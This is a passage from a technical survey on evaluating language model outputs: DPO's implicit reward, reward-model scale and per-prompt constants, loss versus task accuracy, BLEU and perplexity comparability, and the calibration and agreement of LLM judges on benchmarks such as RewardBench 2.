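| A | 0.50 | 2.0 | 3.695 | 0.814 | 0.49 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.0 | 0.300 | 0.066 | −1.51 |
| C | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.544 | 0.120 | −0.51 |

With the penalty, the wrong Answer B still has a probability of 6.6%, which a smaller β would reduce. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution* that multiplying all rewards by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by that constant. Two reward models that rank every response identically can therefore lead to different policies.

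In the last column, A is 1.0 above C and 2.0 above B, exactly the gaps between their rewards. Solving the formula for the reward shows why:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Computing $Z(x)$ would mean adding up every possible response. The Bradley–Terry model, however, uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $Z(x)$ cancels in that difference. Rafailov and colleagues put the remaining terms into the Bradley–Terry loss and replaced π* with the policy in training:

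$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

The chosen response $y_c$ and the rejected response $y_r$ are fixed texts in the dataset, so the optimiser can differentiate their probabilities directly, as with cross-entropy, and needs no policy-gradient estimator.

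If training starts with the policy equal to the reference policy, the DPO loss starts at 0.693 on every pair. Suppose β = 0.1, and the log-probability of the chosen response then rises by 2 while that of the rejected response falls by 3. The gap between them has grown by 5, which β scales to 0.5, so the loss falls to 0.474. The loss would be the same if the log-probability of the chosen response had fallen by 3 and that of the rejected response by 8. A falling DPO loss therefore doesn't guarantee that the policy has become more likely to write the chosen response.

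Rafailov and colleagues needed a separate scorer to find out whether DPO produced better text. With GPT-4 as the judge, summaries from a DPO policy beat human-written summaries about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO with a learned reward model. Their models had at most 6 billion parameters.

### The implicit reward

Once trained, a DPO policy can also score text. For any prompt and response, one can compute

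$$\hat{r}_\theta(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

which Rafailov and colleagues treat as an implicit reward. It meets the definition of a scorer, and it makes the line between loss and scorer hard to draw. The same parameters define the policy, the loss and the reward. The reward is even a difference of two losses, the total cross-entropy of the response under the reference policy minus its total under the trained policy, multiplied by β. If a response costs 12 nats under the reference policy and 10 under the trained one, its implicit reward at β = 0.1 is 0.2.

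The DPO loss takes two responses and a label, whereas the implicit reward takes one response and no label. The loss is low when the policy fits the label. The method's accompanying code returns the loss and the implicit reward as separate outputs. The implicit reward also differs from a score based on one model's cross-entropy, because it is 0 for any response that is equally predictable under the trained and reference policies, however predictable that response is.

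Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, extend the idea to pairs of models where neither was trained from the other. Under mild conditions, the log-probability ratio of any two models equals the reward that would turn the first into the second, up to a constant for each prompt. They apply this to small versions of Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.2, with the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

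The raw log-ratio was misleading for tokens that neither model was likely to produce. If one model gives a junk token a probability of one in ten trillion and the other one in a billion, the log-ratio is 9.2, while a sensible word with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6 has a log-ratio of 1.1. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied each log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities. "Freedom" then had the highest weighted score for Llama relative to Gemma, and "Love" had the second lowest, above only a formatting token. This kind of implicit reward describes a difference between two models, which may not correspond to anything annotators preferred.

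### How well validation loss predicts performance on tasks

Pretraining teams use validation loss to choose between designs, although they want a model that does well on tasks. This assumes that models with the same loss perform equally well, and that performance improves predictably enough as loss falls for researchers to extrapolate from small models to large ones.

Good evidence supports the first assumption when the training data are similar. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compared models of different sizes, trained with different methods of stretching a limited supply of text. Average accuracy on five benchmarks followed a single curve when plotted against validation loss, whatever the size or method. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, cite earlier work in which the correspondence held even across architectures, as long as the pretraining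 data stayed the same. They assume this correspondence in their own experiments.

The assumption can fail when models are trained on different data. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed models trained on two text collections, C4 and RedPajama. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, RedPajama looked like the better training data when the validation text came from C4, but C4 looked better when the validation text was programming code. RedPajama includes code and C4 has very little, so training on RedPajama probably lowered the loss on code without a matching gain on CoQA.

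The same paper casts doubt on the second assumption. Of 46 tasks in an earlier study, only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, performance jumped suddenly, got worse, rose and fell, or showed no clear trend. This is compatible with the first assumption, because every model could make the same jump at the same loss. Some of the irregularity comes from the test setup. Performance on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one study but improved steadily in another, which used a different number of answer choices and differed in other details.

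Small differences in loss are a weak guide to which model is better. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) trained seven variants of a 150-million-parameter model. All seven had higher average accuracy than the baseline's 41.0%, but ranking them by loss gave a different order from ranking them by accuracy. A difference of 0.05 in loss corresponded to only one or two percentage points of accuracy, and scores on individual tasks were noisy at that model size.

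To reduce this noise, researchers often measure how improbable the reference answer is in bits per byte, as the Olmo 3 team did with its small trial models. If a model gives the four-byte answer "1989" a probability of 0.25, the answer scores 2 bits, or 0.5 bits per byte. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) found that this measure gave smoother trends than accuracy and, where the trend was clear, nearly the same best batch size as validation loss. *The COUNT* uses it as its main measure, averaged over 74 task configurations. But bits per byte is itself a cross-entropy, so its agreement with validation loss is weaker evidence than agreement between loss and accuracy.

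Loss can rise while accuracy improves. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) trained conventional language models on the same data for so long that their validation loss began to rise, yet their performance on tasks often kept improving. This can happen because accuracy on a multiple-choice question depends only on which option has the lowest loss. If the loss on the right option rises from 2.0 to 2.3 and the loss on the wrong option rises from 2.5 to 3.2, the model assigns both a lower probability than before, but the gap in favour of the right option grows from 0.5 to 0.9.

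Averaging also discards information. A model could get better at predicting common function words and worse at predicting years while its average loss stayed the same, and it might then get the Berlin Wall question wrong. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) addresses this by training a network to predict future task accuracy from past accuracies and the losses on individual tokens.

*How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) found that the pretraining loss of models trained on chemical data did not reliably predict their gains on specific tasks. It suggests periodically testing candidate models on a small validation set from the task itself.

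## What the absolute value of each score means

How a reward of 3.2 or a BLEU of 0.7 can be used depends on the scorer. Picking the best of several responses to one prompt only requires scores that put them in the right order. Filtering a dataset by a minimum score requires a 3.2 on one prompt to mean the same as a 3.2 on another. Comparing results from two research groups requires the numbers to be on the same scale, even if the groups used different scorers or settings.

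### The constant that preference pairs leave free

Take any reward model *r* and add a constant $c(x)$ that can differ between prompts but is the same for every response to one prompt:

$$r'(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)$$

For two responses to the same prompt, the constant cancels:

$$r'(x, y_1) - r'(x, y_2) = r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)$$

The Bradley–Terry probability depends only on this difference, so *r* and *r′* have the same loss on every preference pair. Collecting more pairs doesn't help distinguish them, because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt.

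Suppose a reward model gives 2.0 to Answer A, which has the right date for the Berlin Wall, and 0.0 to Answer B. For the question "What is the capital of Australia?", it gives 1.0 to "Canberra" and −1.0 to "Sydney". Adding 4 to both Australian scores makes them 5.0 and 3.0. The model still predicts that 88% of annotators prefer the right answer to each question, but "Sydney" now scores higher than Answer A.

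The constant $c(x)$ doesn't affect reinforcement learning with a KL penalty either. In the formula for the best policy, it multiplies the weight of every response to a prompt by the same factor, $e^{c(x)/\beta}$, which cancels when the weights are divided by their total.

### Rescaling rewards

Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026) point out in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* that the best policy depends on the ratio of the reward to the penalty strength β, so rescaling the rewards changes that policy. The table uses the same starting probabilities for the three Berlin Wall answers as before (0.50, 0.30 and 0.20) and fixes β at 1.

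| | Rewards 1, 0, 0.5 | Rewards 2, 0, 1 | Rewards 4, 0, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (right, short) | 0.683 | 0.814 | 0.939 |
| B (wrong year) | 0.151 | 0.066 | 0.010 |
| C (right, padded) | 0.166 | 0.120 | 0.051 |

A benchmark that counts correctly ranked pairs would give these three reward models the same accuracy, but the first leads to a policy that gives the wrong year fifteen times as often as the policy from the last. A developer who swaps one reward model for another therefore has to choose β again.

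The scale of a reward model's scores is less arbitrary than their additive constant, because the Bradley–Terry loss fits the gaps between scores to how often annotators agree. If annotators always agreed, the loss would keep falling as the gaps grew, and the final scale would depend on when the developers stopped training.

GRPO standardises rewards within each group of responses, which removes both their scale and any constant added to all of them. Doubling every reward also doubles the group's standard deviation, so the advantages stay the same. If the KL penalty is a separate term in the loss, the rescaling does not affect training.

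RewardBench 2, by Malik and colleagues, also tests whether the gaps between scores are sensible. It includes 102 questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". If a reward model gives "red" 3.0, "green" 1.5 and "brown" 1.0, it ranks both right answers above the wrong one, but the gap between "red" and "green" is three times the gap between "green" and "brown". In training, such scores would push a policy towards always saying "red" more strongly than they would push it away from "brown". The test gives credit both for the ranking and for keeping the gap between right answers smaller than the gap to wrong ones. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the benchmark's overall leader, scored 81.2 on these questions, while a 70-billion-parameter LLM judge scored 90.6 despite a lower overall average.

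### What the constants contain in practice

A trained reward model still ends up with some constant for each prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested whether these constants are useful. Their protocol, Poolwise, pools the responses to many prompts, keeps the 30% with the highest scores and measures their average quality using separate labels. The main pool contains 1,512 responses from Nvidia's HelpSteer dataset, four for each of 378 prompts. One annotator rated each response for helpfulness from 0 to 4.

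Choosing 454 responses at random would give an average rating of 2.83, and choosing them by the human ratings would give 3.73. The responses chosen by six open reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters averaged between 3.20 and 3.33.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski then removed the constants. For each prompt, they had two small language models write twelve more responses, computed the reward model's average score on those, and subtracted it from the scores of the original four. This doesn't change the order of the responses within a prompt, so every best-of-n choice stays the same. But the average rating of the selected responses fell for all six reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The largest drop was for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, where the subtraction replaced half of the selected responses, which had an average rating of 3.31, with responses that averaged 2.65.

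Three of the six models learned only from preference pairs, so their loss never penalized a wrong constant. They lost 0.15 to 0.33 points, while the three trained on ratings lost 0.07 to 0.15. The theory shows that preference pairs allow any constants, but it doesn't show that training will produce arbitrary ones. The same network scores every prompt, so if it learns to rank the responses to one prompt by scoring accurate, relevant text higher, it will probably give high scores to all the responses to a prompt when they are all accurate and relevant.

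Across prompts, the models' average scores correlated with the average human ratings at 0.40 to 0.58. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced every prompt with the same generic instruction, the correlations fell to between −0.03 and 0.15. The responses had not changed, so the useful part of the constant seems to come from how well they fit their prompt.

They also tested whether training on each prompt's average rating improves selection. They trained small Qwen3 models on 5,239 HelpSteer prompts, using the squared-error loss that splits into errors in the differences between responses and in the prompt's average. One version used the correct averages, another used averages shuffled between prompts, and a third left the averages out of the loss. They trained each version five times with different random seeds.

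| Model size | Gain in selected rating over shuffled averages | Gain over omitted averages | Pair accuracy with correct averages | Pair accuracy with omitted averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.122 | 0.095 | 73.4% | 74.2% |
| 1.7 billion | 0.111 | 0.118 | 75.3% | 76.1% |

Correct averages improved the selection with every seed. However, the version without averages was slightly better at ranking responses to the same prompt, so a developer who chose a model by pair accuracy would have got a worse selection. In a second experiment, on pairs from the newer HelpSteer2 dataset, the 1.7-billion-parameter version with correct averages selected responses rated 0.18 points higher than those a Bradley–Terry model selected.

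The constants also contain a lot of noise. The human ratings in HelpSteer2 hardly differ between prompts on average, yet 34% to 64% of the variance in the six models' scores lies between prompts. A cut-off such as "keep everything above 3.2" therefore has to be set again for each dataset. Thresholds that kept 30% of the responses in one half of HelpSteer kept 26% to 35% in the other half, but for five of the six models they kept 46% to 60% of the responses in HelpSteer2.

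The benefit for models trained on the selected data is also unproven. In a preliminary experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski ran preference training on data filtered with and without the constants and detected no difference between the resulting policies. Omitting the constants does lower the quality of the selected responses on other kinds of data. The share that followed precise instructions fell by 6 to 11 percentage points, and the selected news summaries covered less of the required content for five of the six models.

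*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) removes the constants by replacing each raw reward with the share of the starting model's responses to the same prompt that score lower, counting ties as half. For example, a response that scores higher than 70 out of 100 gets 0.70. This share depends only on how the reward model ranks the responses, so it can be compared between reward models whose raw scales differ. The share is estimated from a sample, and the paper's error bound implies that with 100 sampled responses, the estimates are within 0.14 of the true shares with 95% probability.

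A calibrated reward of 0.70 has a clear meaning, but it depends on the starting model. A response at 0.30 may still be correct if that model almost always gets the date of the Wall right, and a response at 0.70 may be wrong if the question is very hard. Calibration sets the starting model's average to 0.5 on every prompt, which removes the differences between prompts that helped in Poolwise. That matters little in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, which compares responses to the same prompt. Balashankar and colleagues found that calibrated rewards gave a better trade-off between win rate and KL divergence than several other methods on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, and a similar trade-off on summaries.

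### Why BLEU figures are hard to compare

BLEU ranges from 0 to 1, or from 0 to 100 in many papers, but good translations rarely score near the top. In the original BLEU paper, Papineni and colleagues reported that a human translator's work scored 0.35 against four references and 0.26 against two. Extra references give a translation more to match, so scores based on different numbers of references can't be compared.

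How a program splits text into words also changes the score. Suppose the Berlin Wall reference and all the answers end with a full stop. If the program leaves the full stop attached to the year, Answer A scores 0.544 and Answer B 0.841, as before. If it treats the full stop as a separate word, every answer gains a match. A's score rises to 0.608, but B's falls to 0.751 because the wrong year is no longer at the end. The gap between them roughly halves with the same text.

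The score for a test set also depends on how the sentences are combined. For a test set made up of A, B and the short answer "9 November 1989", without full stops, the standard calculation gives 0.547, while averaging the three sentence scores without smoothing gives 0.462.

Matt Post found in 2018 that common settings could move a published BLEU score by as much as 1.8 points on the 100-point scale, more than many claimed improvements. He released SacreBLEU, which applies a standard tokenisation to the references and prints the settings next to the score, so that two systems can be compared on the same test set. A 30 on German news still isn't comparable with a 30 on Finnish speeches, because sentence length, subject and grammar all affect how many n-grams match by chance. In a language with many word endings, a translation can contain the right word but fail to match the reference because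 the ending differs.

Token F1 has a similar problem, since shortening the reference to the bare date more than halved Answer B's score.

### Perplexity and bits per byte

Perplexity is an average per token, and different models split the same text into different numbers of tokens. Suppose two models each give "The Berlin Wall fell on 9 November 1989" a total loss of 16 nats, so both assign it the same probability. One splits it into 8 tokens, so its average loss is 2 and its perplexity is $e^2 = 7.4$. The other splits it into 16 tokens, so its average loss is 1 and its perplexity is 2.7. The second model looks much better only because its tokens are smaller and each is easier to predict.

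Bits per byte avoids this, because the number of bytes doesn't depend on the tokeniser. If *L* is the total loss in nats and *B* is the number of bytes, then

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{L}{B \ln 2}$$

The sentence has 39 bytes, so both models get 16 / (39 × 0.693) = 0.59 bits per byte.

This corrects for the tokeniser but not for the text. Legal boilerplate is easier to predict than poetry, so comparing a model's figures on the two tells us little about the model. In the usual encoding, a Russian letter takes two bytes and an unaccented English letter takes one, so the loss on a Russian text is spread over more bytes. Zero isn't a realistic target, because some of what people write is unpredictable, and nobody knows exactly how much. We can therefore compare a figure of 0.59 with another model's figure on the same text to see which model predicts it better, but we can't tell how close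 either is to the best possible prediction.

### How judges use a scale

A judge's prompt can define what each grade means, but judges often use only part of the scale. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that ratings bunched near the top. On a scale from 1 to 10, the better response in a preference pair often got more than 8, and the worse one only slightly less. Ties were so common that, on a five-point scale, Llama 70B gave the better response a strictly higher rating only 50.1% of the time. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found the same bunching in three open judges, whose most likely rating was 5 out of 5 for 55% to 77% of responses.

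*Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) reports that other researchers have found grades compressed towards the middle. The two patterns may reflect different material, since most chat responses from a modern model are at least adequate. In either case, the difference between a 7 and an 8 may not equal that between an 8 and a 9.

The choice of scale also affects the score. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini grade the same answers on 13 numerical scales and converted the grades to a range from 0 to 100. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult chat prompts, the average was 97.4 with a scale from 0 to 5, 93.3 with a scale from 0 to 10, and 88.3 with an unusual scale from 0.3 to 0.7.

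Scales with awkward endpoints caused the largest changes. Compared with grades on the scale from 0 to 5, 16% of grades differed by more than 10 points on a scale from 6 to 7, and 81.5% did on a scale from 6.2 to 7.2. The judge probably tends to write round numbers. If it writes 7 for an excellent answer, the answer gets 100 on the scale from 6 to 7 but only 80 on the scale from 6.2 to 7.2. Few developers would choose such scales, but the four-point difference between two ordinary scales could reverse the order of two similar models if their developers used different ones.

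Judges also differ in how strict they are. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models grade 977 Brazilian school essays from 0 to 1,000. The strictest and most lenient judges were 219 points apart on average. The judges' correlations with human grades were all between 0.47 and 0.56, but correlation doesn't measure strictness, since adding 200 points to every grade leaves it unchanged. With a fixed pass mark, the number of students who fail would depend heavily on the judge.

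Upgrading a judge's model can also change its grading standard. In Sunkavalli's tests, an upgrade within one model family shifted the average grade by as much as 133 points, so a school comparing two years of essays could have seen a large decline caused entirely by the software. Repeating the grading made a judge's scores more stable but not more accurate. Calibrating the judge against 30 to 100 essays graded by people removed most of the error that calibration could remove, but the judge still disagreed with human graders about particular essays.

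Like a reward model's scores, a judge's grades can reflect differences between prompts more than differences between responses to the same prompt. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) describes a judge whose grades correlated at 0.47 with reference labels overall but only 0.27 within prompts. In 67% of comparisons between responses to the same prompt, the judge gave both the same grade. When choosing the best of four responses, it achieved only 21% of the possible improvement over a random choice. Such a judge might be adequate for finding good material across a dataset but poor at choosing between Answers A and C.

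### Correcting a pass rate for the judge's errors

When a judge only marks answers as right or wrong, the share that pass looks like an accuracy. It also includes the judge's mistakes. Two error rates matter. Sensitivity, $q_1$, is the share of right answers that the judge passes. Specificity, $q_0$, is the share of wrong answers that it fails. If the true accuracy is θ, the expected pass rate is

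$$p = \theta\, q_1 + (1 - \theta)(1 - q_0)$$

The first term counts right answers that pass and the second counts wrong answers that pass. Solving for θ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) propose using it for LLM judges and estimating the two error rates from a sample of answers that people have also marked.

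If a judge with 95% sensitivity and 70% specificity passes 60% of a model's answers, the corrected accuracy is (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.65, or about 46%. Out of 1,000 answers, about 462 are right and 538 are wrong. The judge passes 439 of the right ones and 161 of the wrong ones, 600 in total.

With these error rates, the raw rate overstates any true accuracy below 86% and understates any above it. It also shrinks differences between models. A true improvement of 10 percentage points appears as only 6.5, because true differences are multiplied by the denominator, 0.65, in the raw score.

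Correcting the estimate makes it less precise. If people have labeled 100 answers as right and 100 as wrong, and the judge has graded 1,000 others, the variance formula in Lee and colleagues' paper gives a 95% interval of roughly 37% to 56%. The usual interval around the uncorrected 60% is narrower, from 57% to 63%, but misses the true value.

A sample of 200 answers marked only by people would give a slightly better interval, about 39% to 53%. The judge is worth using only if its error rates are low enough. In Lee and colleagues' comparison on Chatbot Arena votes, none of the seven judges was good enough to beat human labels alone, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. The correction still reduced the bias in estimated win rates for all six models they tested on Chatbot Arena.

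Small error rates matter a lot when the thing being counted is rare. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments by different reviewers were similar. The model had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. If it labelled 5% of the pairs similar, the corrected figure would be about 2%, because about 3% of all pairs would be false positives.

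A judge that misses most cases causes the opposite problem, a reported rate that is too low. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that detected only about a fifth of the failure patterns in software agents that handle customers' transactions. If it also caught 20% of individual failures and raised no false alarms, a reported failure rate of 2% would mean a true rate of 10%. The developers had not measured what share of individual failures it caught, so even a reported rate of zero put no upper limit on the true rate.

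The formula is also undefined if the judge passes wrong answers as often as right ones, because the denominator is then zero. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists better-than-random judgment as a condition for using the formula.

A more common problem is that a judge's error rates depend on which model's answers it grades. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on two subjects from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known answers. The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge.

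| | True difference | Raw pass rates | Corrected with shared error rates | PPI++ with separate labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
| Mathematics | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |

In biology, the judge was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen. Its sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses, was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. Applying the same error rates to both models made a misleading result far more misleading, and the true value was well outside the confidence interval.

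PPI++, an alternative correction, starts with a model's accuracy on a sample of its answers that people have labelled. It then adjusts that accuracy by the difference between the judge's pass rates on the full test set and on the labelled sample. If the judge is poor, the adjustment gets little weight, so the estimate stays close to the human labels. In biology, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead. The true difference was just below the PPI++ interval of 5.9 to 23.7 points.

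PPI++ requires new human labels for each model, which is what sharing error rates was meant to avoid. It also requires the labelled sample to resemble the test set. Lee and colleagues show that the basic form of this method becomes biased if the share of right answers in the labelled sample differs from that in the test set. The Rogan–Gladen correction does not, provided that the judge's error rates stay the same. Fiedler recommends measuring those rates separately for each model before relying on either correction.

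## How often each score agrees with people and with checked answers

Researchers test scorers mainly by collecting responses with known labels and counting how often the scorer picks the one with the better label. They test these choices because a reward model can pick the better of two responses every time even if its scores have an arbitrary zero point. The percentage depends on where the labels came from, whether the test compares single responses or whole systems, and how often a random guess would be right.

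### What a test measures

Some labels record which response people preferred, and others record which is correct. A correctness test could pair Answer B, which gives the wrong date for the Berlin Wall, with Answer A or C, but it could not pair A with C because both give the right date. A preference test could include that pair, but if annotators split evenly over C's extra clause, no scorer could agree with more than half of them.

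Scorers can rank whole systems well even when they are poor at judging single responses. Suppose people prefer system X's response to system Y's on 60% of prompts, and a scorer agrees with people on only 60% of prompts, with its mistakes spread at random. It will score X higher on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of prompts. With 1,000 prompts, it has about a 90% chance of ranking X first, and with 10,000 it almost certainly will. Averaging over prompts doesn't remove mistakes that consistently favour one system over another, such as BLEU's underrating of the rule-based translator Systran. A developer choosing between models needs system rankings, while best-of-n and reinforcement learning depend on comparisons between single responses.

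Random guessing is right 50% of the time when choosing between two responses and 25% when choosing among four, so 75% on pairs and 62.5% on sets of four are both halfway between guessing and a perfect score. If annotators can also declare a tie, always giving the same answer may do much better than guessing at random. In *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), people compared 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages on five criteria. They called 94.6% of the pairs a tie on safety and 72.4% on truthfulness. The best of twelve judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched 68.8% of the human labels, but always giving the most common label matched 66.0%. The judge's lead was much larger on macro-F1, which gives "A", "B" and "tie" equal weight however rare they are. It scored 49.4, compared with 28.3 for always giving the most common label.

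### Reward models and judges on RewardBench 2

RewardBench 2, by Malik and colleagues, tests reward models and LLM judges on the same 1,865 prompts in six domains. About 70% of the prompts are previously unpublished requests from real users. Outside the "ties" domain, which allows several right answers, each prompt has one right response and three wrong ones, so random guessing scores 25%. Systems score about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench, which used pairs of responses.

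The labels come from a different source in each domain. For factuality, two language models independently checked each response, and Malik and colleagues kept only the labels on which both agreed. For precise instruction following, a program checked constraints such as "Answer without the letter u". For mathematics, Malik and colleagues verified every item by hand. For the "focus" domain, they had a language model alter the prompt slightly and used the responses to the altered prompts as wrong answers, since these stray from the original question.

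The table shows two reward models with scalar heads and two general models prompted as judges.

| Domain (prompts) | Skywork-V2, 8B (reward model) | INF-ORM, 70B (reward model) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (judge) | Claude Opus 4 (judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality (475) | 84.6 | 74.1 | 75.5 | 82.7 |
| Precise instructions (160) | 66.3 | 41.9 | 61.9 | 41.9 |
| Mathematics (183) | 77.6 | 69.9 | 89.8 | 74.9 |
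| Safety (450) | 96.7 | 96.4 | 88.1 | 89.5 |
| Focus (495) | 98.4 | 90.3 | 80.5 | 86.2 |
| Ties (102) | 81.2 | 86.2 | 81.1 | 83.7 |
| Average | 84.1 | 76.5 | 79.5 | 76.5 |

Both reward models score higher than both judges on safety and focus, the only two categories where one kind of scorer fully outranks the other. Training data probably explains much of this, since Skywork's preference pairs improved both safety and focus scores in the reward models that Malik and colleagues trained. The standard for a proper refusal is also partly a convention, which a reward model can learn from examples but a judge has to infer unless its prompt states it.

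Gemini models have an advantage in mathematics. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored 85.2, also beat every reward model among the benchmark's leaders. Claude Opus 4 did no better than the best reward models, so LLM judges don't always have an advantage here. Performance in mathematics seems to depend mostly on the underlying model. Among the reward models that Malik and colleagues trained, those built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 beat those built on 70-billion-parameter Llama models in this domain, and the choice of preference data made no clear difference.

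The average hides these differences and gives the 102 prompts on ties as much weight as the 495 on focus. With only 160 prompts on precise instructions, the 4.4-point gap between Skywork and Gemini could easily be chance, but their 12.2-point gap in mathematics probably isn't. The judges had a slight advantage because Malik and colleagues tried two prompting formats and reported the better one for each model. These results are from 2025, and much stronger judges have since appeared.

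RewardBench 2 scores predict how useful a reward model is for best-of-n sampling. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 responses to prompts from seven other benchmarks, covering mathematics, code, factual questions and chat. The correlation between a reward model's score and the average quality of its choices was 0.87. For reinforcement learning, the scores mainly helped to identify poor reward models. Reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies, unless they differed from the policy in model lineage or training prompts.

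### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

The audit by Norman and colleagues compares judges released up to March 2026 on both kinds of label. MT-Bench has expert preferences, JudgeBench has objectively correct answers to hard questions, and the original RewardBench has pairs with a chosen and a rejected response.

| | Pairs | Agreement with labels, lowest to highest judge | Cohen's kappa, lowest to highest judge |
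|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 2,391 | 78.8% to 85.1% | 0.38 to 0.51 |
| JudgeBench | 350 | 64.5% to 96.4% | 0.27 to 0.88 |
| RewardBench | 2,981 | 82.9% to 95.6% | 0.62 to 0.90 |

The judges' kappas barely differ on MT-Bench. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 score 0.451, 0.451 and 0.457 there, but 0.309, 0.487 and 0.606 on JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B ranks fifth of 21 on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. Evidently a model can recognise the kind of answer people like without being able to tell whether an answer to a hard question is right, so a developer choosing a judge for mathematics or code learns little from MT-Bench scores.

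Cohen's kappa corrects the observed agreement $p_o$ for the agreement $p_e$ expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Norman and colleagues report that raw agreement on MT-Bench exceeds kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points and attribute the gap to chance, but chance can't account for most of it. They put chance agreement at about one third, since the verdict can be A, B or a tie. At that rate, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. They report a kappa of about 0.48 for a judge with 85% agreement, which corresponds to agreement of only 65%. The likely reason is that their agreement figure leaves out pairs that people called a tie, while kappa appears to include them. A judge with a mediocre kappa may therefore be good at picking a winner but poor at recognising when people would call a tie.

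Norman and colleagues switched off or limited step-by-step reasoning in the models that normally use it, to make the results comparable. JudgeBench includes mathematics and code questions, so the results on it probably understate what those judges can do. Even so, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each matched more than 95% of its labels.

### Trained metrics on summaries and translations

Developers who have thousands of human judgments of one narrow task can train a metric for it. Gehrmann compared such metrics with general models in two experiments. In the experiment on a translation benchmark, CometKiwi beat GPT-4o at judging translations into Chinese and German but not into English. The benchmark's creators had not tried any translation metrics, and had concluded from the general models' errors that hard translation pairs needed more sophisticated methods.

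The other experiment used SEAHORSE, a collection of more than 100,000 human judgments of summaries in several languages. Gehrmann gave language models the same instructions as the annotators and asked whether the source article supported each summary. Some of the data was unavailable, so the test covered 7,793 of 18,330 examples. A metric from the SEAHORSE paper, trained on such judgments, reached a correlation of 0.59 with the human labels. The best language model reached 0.50, even though the models tested included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with large reasoning budgets.

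Gehrmann is cautious about this result. The metric was trained on the same kind of data it was tested on, and quirks in the annotations may have counted against the judges. Another study with a similar setup found that judges beat dedicated metrics. The judges also answered yes or no, while a trained metric can give a graded score, which may correlate better with the labels even if it is right no more often. The experiment supports trying a dedicated metric where one exists, but it doesn't establish that judges are worse at the task.

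Translation has the longest record of such comparisons, because the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) tests scorers against new human ratings every year. In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) compared scorers on 16 language pairs. They measured how well each scorer ranked whole systems using soft pairwise accuracy, which is higher when a scorer is about as confident as the human raters that one system beats another. LLM judges scored highest on this measure.

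Three older metrics that need a reference but no training on human ratings did best on single translations: YiSi-1, BERTScore and chrF. YiSi-1 and BERTScore compare a language model's internal representations of the words in the two texts. chrF is an overlap metric that counts shared sequences of characters instead of words. It gives partial credit for words with different endings, but it would also give Answer B some credit for "1961", which shares its first two digits with "1989". Lavie and colleagues call the result surprising and want further analysis. Part of the reason may be that they had people rate only the half of the source texts whose translations differed most according to chrF, which could have made the remaining differences easier for chrF to detect.

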